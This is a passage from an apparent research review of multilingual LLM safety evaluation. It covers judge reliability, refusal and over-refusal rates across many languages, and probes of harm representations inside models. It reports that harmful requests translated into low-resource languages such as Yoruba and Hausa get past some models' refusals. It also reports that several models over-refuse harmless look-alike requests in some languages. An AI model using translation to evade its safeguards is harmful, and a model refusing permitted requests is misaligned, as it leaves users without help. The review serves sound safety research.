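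The best judges have improved quickly on simpler grading tasks. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistently judges graded the same content in different languages, using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.54. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) reports 0.95 for GPT-6.1 on a different task, checking answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, a specialised judge that cost about a thirtieth as much on this task, averaged 93.4% but fell to 77.5% in Yoruba. In low-resource languages, its main fault was accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English.

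These figures may not carry over to safety, because it is much easier to tell whether a multiple-choice answer is correct than whether a reply is harmful. A judge can also be consistent across languages and still be wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out, so agreement with human graders matters more than agreement with the judge's own English verdicts.

Many researchers skip that check in the languages where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight reported no check of any kind, and three of those graded text in low-resource languages.

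### How much disagreement is noise

Once the replies are labeled, a simple summary is the consistency score, the share of items that the model answers the same way in every language. It should appear alongside the harmful and following rates, because a model that helps with every harmful request in every language also scores 100%.

A perfectly consistent model will usually score less than 100%, since its answers vary from run to run. Suppose each question has one usual yes-or-no answer, the same in every language, and the model strays from it at random with probability p. All k languages agree if none of them strays or all of them do, so

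expected score = (1 − p)^k + p^k

With four languages and p = 5%, the expected score is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴, or about 81%. The model would appear to contradict itself on almost a fifth of the items even if language had no effect. With ten languages, the expected score drops to 60%, so scores from tests with different numbers of languages are not comparable.

Real models don't deviate equally often on every item, so the better baseline is to ask the same questions repeatedly in one language. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful English prompts five times at each of several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 23.6% at temperature 1. If the five runs at temperature 1 had been in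 five languages and received the same labels, the consistency score would have been 76%. Some of these changes are labeling errors by the judge, but a test across languages contains those too. Borderline requests were the least stable, especially those for copyrighted text.

Measuring a model's consistency across repeat runs only in English may set the baseline too high. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and found that the models' answers varied more in low-resource languages. Repeat runs in each language would show how much of a low consistency score comes from this variation, and how much from answers that are stable within each language but differ between languages.

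Noise also inflates the gap between the best and worst languages, which is often a report's headline figure. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated a system with the same 10% error rate in every language. With ten languages, the average gap was 9.2 points at 100 cases per language and still 4.6 points at 400.

The margin of error on such a gap is usually calculated with the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. This fails here because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative, so the interval never included zero even when the true gap was zero. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results between languages many times and checking whether the real gap is larger than the gaps in the shuffled data. They also estimate that it takes about 200 cases per language to reliably detect one language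 with an error rate ten points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a difference of five points.

### An example with 75 prompts

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) illustrates the uses and limits of a small test. Gaikwad put harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the prompts and another labelled the replies, and the test took about two hours on a laptop. None of the 75 English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in the other languages.

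With no unsafe replies in 75 tries, the true rate in English could plausibly be anywhere up to 4%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe replies in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for 75 tries it gives 3/75, or 4%.

That is still well below 9.3%, and Gaikwad's significance test gives a probability of 0.0013 for a result this lopsided if the true rates were equal. But the test treats all 450 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in six languages, so the evidence is weaker than that probability would normally imply. The evidence for any single language is weaker still, because each had only five to eight unsafe replies. Of the 35 unsafe replies, 24 were to just 25 "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text and so leave more room for translation errors.

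The gap is probably real for this set-up, but its cause is unknown. Gaikwad lists four possible causes that the test cannot separate: translation errors, mistakes by the labelling program, too little pretraining data in the language, and cultural framing. Restricting the test to prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 points, which is some evidence against translation errors as the cause. Gaikwad did no similar check on the labels. The 24% unsafe rate on contextual requests in Yoruba comes from six replies that the program labelled unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker has read them.

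Gaikwad calls the rates a lower bound because localised prompts tend to expose more failures. That seems too confident, since a bad translation can lower the rate by making a harmful request harmless or raise it by hiding the words that would have triggered a refusal. A labelling program can also err in either direction. Repeat runs would help too, since the same model's labels changed often in Larsen's test.

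Gaikwad left the test's 25 requests for copyrighted text out of the results because they created a false difference between the languages. The model reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, which made its behaviour look better in Yoruba.

### What the industry advises

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief covers testing for help with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, but most of its advice applies to other multilingual tests. It warns against relying only on machine-translated English tests, unvalidated LLM judges or a single overall score. Evaluators should validate a judge separately for each language and cultural context, and report results by language, by dialect or script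 where relevant, by type of harm and by the method used to draw out the answer, along with how much the graders disagreed.

The brief also recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately, because a failure may come from either the model or the filters around it. It warns that a model may effectively have seen a translated test already if its training data included the English original.

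The Forum favours prompts that native speakers write from scratch, since prompts translated from English can miss harms that have no English equivalent. But such prompts have no exact counterpart in other languages, so an evaluator can't compute a consistency score from them. A test of value consistency needs parallel prompts as well.

Reporting results in this much detail takes many more cases. With ten languages, five types of harm and the 200 cases per group that Sabadin and colleagues suggest, an evaluator needs 10,000 graded replies. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers $0.20 per reply, and at that price three people could grade every reply for $6,000. Finding graders may be harder than paying them, particularly for the Forum's own subjects, where graders need to know both the language and the science of the weapon.

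## Measuring refusals in each language

A refusal test puts two sets of requests to a model in each language. One set asks for harmful help, and the evaluator counts how often the model gives it. The other set contains harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and the evaluator counts how often the model turns them down:

over-refusal rate = refused harmless requests / all harmless requests

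The harmless look-alikes need to closely resemble the harmful prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, pairs each of 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmless question is whether to clean a toilet with ammonia, bleach or both. Mixing the two chemicals makes a toxic gas, and a model that refuses to answer for that reason withholds the warning the user needs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) keeps the sentence of the harmful request and replaces only the dangerous item with something harmless, such as a prop knife.

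A model that refuses every prompt or can't write the language gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model, before any safety training in Hausa, "refused" all 500 harmful Hausa prompts. But a judge rated 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. It often failed to engage with the Hausa at all.

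### The gap in 2023 and the replication of 2026

The first large multilingual tests found that models gave unsafe answers more often outside English. Wang, Tu and colleagues reported this in 2023 using XSafety, a set of safety prompts in ten languages. Tests the same year with MultiJail, the set of 315 harmful requests whose translation errors were discussed earlier, found that the problem was worst in low-resource languages.

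Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test in 2026 with 13 newer models. They collected 81,900 replies, or two from each model to each request in each of ten languages. They compared three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The gap had disappeared for most of the models. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 were all slightly safer in the low-resource languages, by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no difference, and Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B was 0.7 points less safe.

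According to the paper's summary, every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but in the paper's own list Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in the low-resource languages. Three other models had much larger gaps: 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (a small model from the Korean company LG) and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases of 2025 and 2026, but EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024.

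Those three models account for the entire average gap. Across all 13 models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference of 2.3 points. Without the three, the average gap is −0.2 points. Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They cannot have treated each reply as independent, because chance would then almost never produce a 2.3-point difference between two groups of more than 20,000 replies. They also mark Mistral's gap as significant but not the two larger ones, without saying why.

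The result is encouraging but limited. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or similar data. The replication included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the models closed the gap by refusing more requests of every kind in Bengali or Swahili. Three languages are also a small sample of the low-resource ones.

### More refusals of everything in Korean

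Lee and colleagues ran both halves of the test for one language other than English, Korean. Their main experiment compares the two languages on 14 models, using harmful prompts that professional testers wrote to be hard to refuse. The table shows the share of prompts that the models refused, averaged over closed models (available only through their developer's service) and open models (whose weights anyone can download).

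| Prompts | Closed, English | Closed, Korean | Open, English | Open, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 61.2% | 65.9% | 23.2% | 26.5% |
| Harmless | 7.0% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

The closed models refused more prompts in Korean than in English but were no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their refusal rate rose almost as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. The difference between the two rates, a rough measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart, was 54.2 points in English and 54.6 in Korean. A test using only harmful prompts would therefore make the models look safer in Korean. When the prompts also had Korean people, places and institutions in them, the closed models refused 14.7% of the harmless ones, twice the English figure.

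But Lee and colleagues also scored how harmful each answer was, and in 12 of the 14 models, the answers that were not refusals contained fewer harmful details in Korean than in English. One explanation is that the testers had refined the prompts in English, mostly against American models, and the wording lost some of its effect in translation.

To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences. The models then complied with only 9.6% of harmful requests on average. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Five open models from outside Korea (DeepSeek, Kimi, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) complied more often in Korean, by 6 percentage points. So for the open models, the direction of the language gap depended on the wording of the requests.

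### Eight open models in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the widest of the recent comparisons. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an established English test, and produced several English versions of each, plus translated and localised versions in 59 other languages. An LLM judge labelled the replies. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and the last gives the over-refusal rate.

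| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
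| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Testing a model only in English can be misleading. Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to almost no English prompts but to about one in seven translated prompts. Llama and Gemma did worse in English than their average across other languages, much as Zhang and colleagues found with the Grok models.

Only Qwen3.5 combined very few harmful answers with little over-refusal. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gave just as few harmful answers but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Between versions, the small Apertus model's rate of harmful answers on translated prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from refusing more in general.

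These over-refusal rates are probably too high. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample of prompts in 11 languages. The specialists agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Refusing such a prompt may be the right response, but it counts toward the over-refusal rate.

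Averages over 59 languages also hide large differences between them. Llama gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated prompts in Dutch and 16.0% in Yoruba, so its lower average outside English doesn't reflect how it responds to Yoruba speakers. Apertus-v1.5's rate was 0.1% in German and Chinese but 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. On localised Hausa prompts it reached 38.6%, against an average of 1.8%.

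Localising the prompts lowered the share of harmful answers for most models but raised it for Apertus-8B. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and only swapped general terms for local names, the two versions produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version got one in both. An evaluator who tests only translations will therefore miss some harmful answers.

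### South Asian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. They wrote the prompts in English about local subjects such as caste, religion and Indian politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

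Over all prompts, 1.0% of the replies from xAI's Grok-3 were unsafe, compared with 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.3% for Llama 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini, 45.5% for Mistral-7B v0.2 and 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B. The Mistral and Qwen models are small and old. The judge was also instructed to count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so a model that is merely bad at Odia gets a worse safety score. Part of those two models' high rates probably reflects ignorance more than willingness to help with harm.

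The main finding is that the same model got the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. By the earlier formula for random deviations, a model would get this score if it departed from its usual label only 16% of the time, or in about two of the 12 languages. The judge's errors could account for a good part of these departures, since its agreement with human labels was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

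The results on harmless prompts are easier to interpret. Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. With 125 harmless prompts per language, the margin of error on the Telugu figure is about seven points. Llama 4 had no gap on harmful requests in the MultiJail replication, so speakers of South Asian languages may be more likely to notice it refusing ordinary questions than lacking safeguards.

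Pattnayak and Chowdhuri find that models respond differently across South Asian languages, with more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi and more ambiguous ones in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. They publish no unsafe rates for English, so their figures don't show how much the rate in any of these languages differs from the rate in English.

### African languages

Some of the largest remaining gaps are in African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin on six models. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and 1 point lower in Pidgin.

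Two of the other models gave harmful answers more often in Pidgin than in English, but less often in Yoruba. Compared with English, Qwen3 32B's rate was 15 points higher in Pidgin and 12 points lower in Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 12 points higher and 23 points lower. The models understood Yoruba poorly, so their lower rates in it are weak evidence of safety. Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, and the models presumably understood enough of it to help but not always enough to refuse.

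Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, open models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters, on translated and localised prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. They published no rate of harmful answers because they considered LLM judges too unreliable in these languages, and they did not measure over-refusal.

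Oppong and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce a phrase from a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalents. This probability averaged 1.05% for translated prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Hausa had the highest figures, at 3.6% and 4.0%, and the other three languages were all below 0.3%. They conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases.

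That conclusion is too strong. A model can decline in words that are not on the list, and the paper gives no matching figure for English. Native speakers who read the replies found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, even though the average probability of a listed phrase in that language was only about 0.2%. When one of them asked for help opening a fake bank account, Llama answered in Swahili that it could not open accounts or carry out financial transactions.

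The native speakers' notes also show how often the models failed to understand. Qwen2.5 mistook a question in Twi for Wolof and replied with an apology in French. Mistral produced strings of Amharic letters that were not words. AfriqueQwen, a model with extra pretraining on African languages and no safety training, replied to one question in Twi with a reference to the First Epistle to Timothy, then repeated the question. This may be because much of the Twi text online is scripture.

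A reply that appears harmful may be useless. When the speakers asked Mistral in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, the reply promised a buyer and then gave a list that began with the word "goods". Oppong and colleagues cite this reply as proof that the model understood the request and complied, but the native speaker noted only limited understanding.

The labels that native speakers gave for Akinode and colleagues are firmer evidence that models still give many harmful answers in African languages.

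### Do the models, the languages or the prompts explain the disagreement?

Differences between the models explain most of the variation in the gaps. In each test, every model got the same prompts in the same languages, yet the gaps ranged from below zero to 17 points in the MultiJail replication and to 13 points in the 60-language comparison. Size doesn't explain these differences, since Apertus-70B had a larger gap on translated prompts than Apertus-8B, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had one of the largest gaps in its test. Openness doesn't explain them either, since Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS are both open and gave very few harmful answers in nearly every language. Apertus had a gap even though its developers post-trained it on an unusually multilingual mix of data. Age probably matters, because several of the worst results come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

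The choice of languages also matters, but harmful answers don't simply become more common as the amount of online text in a language falls. Olmo's highest rates were in Albanian (25.8%), Bengali (25.1%) and Greek (24.4%), while in Amharic, which has far less text online than Greek, it gave harmful answers to only 7.8% of prompts. As with Pidgin and Yoruba, a model may be most likely to give harmful answers in languages that it understands fairly well but in which its refusals are unreliable. In a language it barely understands, it can't give much of an answer. This is an interpretation, and Hausa, where Olmo's rate was 21.8%, doesn't fit it neatly. Neuwinger and colleagues calculated their rates over all prompts and did not report irrelevant replies separately, so their figures can't show whether it is right.

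The choice of prompts can reverse the gap between English and translation. On the HarmBench requests, Gemma-4 gave harmful answers less often in translation than in English. On a second set of 500 requests, from WildGuardMix, it gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the requests in English and 3.2% in translation. Olmo and the first two Apertus models gave harmful answers more often in translation on both sets, while Llama gave them more often in English on both. A gap that appears on two unrelated sets of prompts is much better evidence about a model than a gap on one set.

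Lee and colleagues' finding therefore seems sound for the harmful requests they tested on leading models in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but it can't be extended to Twi, Yoruba or Odia. Neuwinger and colleagues covered far more languages but only open models, so neither study tested closed models in the languages where open ones did worst.

### How few languages anyone tests

Even 60 languages are less than 1% of the world's living languages, and most safety research covers far fewer. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024. It found that the field focused heavily on English, that the imbalance was growing, and that even non-English languages with plenty of data got little attention.

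Specialists checked Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts in only 11 languages, ten of them European and the other Chinese. No specialist reviewed the Hausa prompts, so the 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5, one of the most alarming figures in the comparison, depends entirely on software that wrote the prompts, translated them and graded the replies.

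## Finding out whether a refusal gap comes from pretraining or safety training

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Hausa, its pretraining data may have contained too little Hausa for it to recognise the harm, or its mostly English safety training may not have taught it to refuse in Hausa. The first problem is much more expensive to fix, because pretraining text is slow to collect and costly to train on, while a developer can train a finished model on a few thousand examples of refusals fairly cheaply.

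### The case for pretraining

Shen and colleagues made the best-known case that the gap comes from pretraining in 2024, using Llama 2, a long-outdated Meta model. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful responses in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). Then they gave it two kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from people's rankings to score answers, and the main model learns to write answers that score well. They machine-translated the same English examples and rankings into every language, so each language had the same amount of safety data. They also tested Meta's own chat version.

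| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

(The paper also prints the reductions, but those for the high-resource languages are three points too large, so the gaps here come from the rates themselves.)

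Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, even though it opened during safety training. The safety data was balanced across languages, so they argue that a shortage of safety examples can't explain the gap. They think the model had learned too little of the low-resource languages in pretraining to make use of the examples.

Two other results support this conclusion. Fine-tuning on English examples alone cut the rate of harmful answers in English from 86% to 43%, but fine-tuning on Kamba examples alone left the rate in Kamba at 75%, compared with 74% before. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%, so RLHF in Hausa or Igbo was rewarding answers more or less at random.

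Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build on these results in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call pretraining the bottleneck and conclude that later safety training cannot make up for it in low-resource languages. They acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues and need replication.

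### Weak points in the argument

The similar refusal rates in the base model are weak evidence for either explanation. A base model has not yet learned to refuse, so both explanations predict a small gap for Hausa at this stage.

The safety data was also balanced in amount but not in quality. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, the Hausa training study, reports that machine translation softens harmful wording and that human editors had to restore the harmful meaning. If the translated "bad" answer in a pair no longer sounds bad, a reward model can learn little from that pair, however good its Hausa is. This may explain some of the chance-level accuracy.

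The reward model also worked poorly in the high-resource languages. RLHF started from the fine-tuned model and raised its harmful rate in those languages from 57.4% to 66.0%. Because RLHF failed even in English and French, this result is weak evidence about what it could do in Hausa with a better reward model.

Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of more pretraining by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual translation data, some of it in low-resource languages. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. They conclude that more low-resource text helps to some extent. But both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points, when it should have narrowed if a lack of low-resource text had caused it.

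This result doesn't refute the pretraining explanation, because the paper doesn't report how much of the extra text was in the five low-resource languages. The change is also too small to interpret. Only 28.2% of the fine-tuned model's replies in those languages were on topic, and the harmful rate is calculated from those replies alone. Even with 500 prompts per language, the margin of error on the 70.6% harmful rate would be more than three points. The experiment also added text without varying its quality, so it can't show whether noisy or one-sided text weakens refusals.

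Lucas and colleagues avoid translation in their own test, which ran 20 safety classifiers (programs that label content as harmful or harmless) on text in 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the classifiers were 82.8% accurate on Standard American English and 67.1% on average across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut this 15.7-point gap to at most 0.2 points, although the classifiers still missed harmful content about six points more often in six of the dialects. Because later training removed nearly all of the overall gap, the test supports the rival explanation at least as well, though Lucas and colleagues stress the remaining six points and read them as a limit on what later training can repair. The test is also weak evidence about Hausa, since a model trained on a lot of American English has already learned most of any other English dialect.

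Those who attribute the gap to pretraining say they would change their minds if a reward model trained only on high-resource data judged low-resource answers as accurately as high-resource ones, or if better tokenisation closed the reward-model gap by itself. They would also do so if multilingual RLHF alone matched the gains of a method they class as a pretraining remedy.

### Safety training in more languages

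A reward model at chance level is an obstacle to RLHF, but not to safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* with RefusEU, their dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal, which is the preferred answer, and a harmful answer.

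The researchers started with modified versions of Llama 3.1 that lacked working refusals and trained them on different selections of languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over six languages they call high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they call low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

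| Safety training data | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough and that multilingual training works. The 70B model's results support this. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages brought both below 2%. But the English-only run used a twelfth as much data, so the number of examples may explain part of the difference.

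The paper also says that the balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but its own figures show that balanced training did worst of the four in the 8B model's low-resource languages. English-only training did better there, possibly because the model switched languages. After English-only training, the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so many of the refusals were probably in English.

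Training the 8B model on Latvian examples alone cut harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, whereas Shen and colleagues' training in Kamba did not help. Latvian has far more text online than Kamba, and "low-resource" covers a wide range. RefusEU counts even Polish as low-resource, while other researchers class it as high-resource because it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. RefusEU therefore shows that safety training works in moderately resourced European languages, but a lack of pretraining text could still limit it in Kamba or Hausa. The models had also been through Meta's safety training before losing their refusals, and what remained of that training may have made retraining easier.

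Neuwinger and colleagues covered far more languages. They trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, using fine-tuning followed by DPO, and tested them in 60. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1, from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo 3 and from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus. It fell almost as much in languages absent from this training data as in those included. Each model's pretrained knowledge stayed the same, so a lack of pretraining can't explain why these averages started high.

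As safety improved, over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo, and Llama's score on a test of school mathematics dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. The harmful share counts irrelevant replies as safe, so a model that became worse at a language would look safer. This probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because over-refusal fell for Apertus, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the improvement in the weakest languages is real.

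### Reading harm inside the model

The studies so far infer the cause from a model's answers. Other researchers look for it in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The list has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers record it at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, for several hundred harmful prompts and several hundred harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v that points from harmless to harmful, and any new prompt x then gets a score:

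s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the list for that prompt, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The AUC is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a refusal seems to require a score above some level. Suppose harmful English prompts score around 10, harmless ones around 2, and the model refuses above 6. If harmful Swahili prompts score around 5 and harmless ones around −1, the Swahili AUC could be perfect, but the model would refuse almost nothing in Swahili.

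In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Yet a direction computed only from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored lower along this direction than they did in high-resource languages.

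If the signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal, strengthening it should make the model refuse more harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier on the signal from high-resource languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they boosted the signal while the model wrote its answer. Without retraining the model, this raised refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

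Even after the boost, the models did not refuse about a third of the harmful requests, for reasons that varied by model. With Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled the prompt in 94% of these cases, so the harm signal was unclear. With Qwen, the classifier had labelled the prompt correctly in 68% of them. Llama's cases were split evenly between correct and incorrect labels. The measure doesn't separate harmful replies from irrelevant ones, so a missed refusal is not always a harmful answer.

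### Harmless prompts that look harmful

How well a signal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones depends on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. A request for bomb instructions and a request for a soup recipe differ in topic, vocabulary and often length. A model could tell them apart in Amharic by recognizing a few familiar words, without understanding what the person wants. Telling a question about killing a person from one about killing a computer process is much harder.

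Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested how much this matters. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity for English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The harmful prompts came with either clearly harmless instructions or harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call hard negatives. With the clearly harmless set, prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the look-alikes. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

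| Language | Clearly harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The result for Amharic is not clearly better than chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from another developer, showed nearly the same pattern. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself is worse in languages with fewer resources, and that easy comparisons had hidden this.

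They used machine-translated prompts, which is risky because a single word may determine whether a prompt is harmful. To check the translations, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored equally well, but the AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it can't be ruled out, because the check measures character overlap across the whole text and could miss a mistake in the decisive word.

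It is also unclear whether a shortage of text caused the drop. The link between resources and the drop was statistically significant after controlling for translation quality, but not after also controlling for the number of tokens the model needs per word. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu, and about one in Mandarin, for each word of the equivalent English text. Splitting words into many tokens might blur the signal by itself, although Hindi takes about as many tokens as Amharic and had a much smaller drop. Nine languages are too few to separate the two factors.

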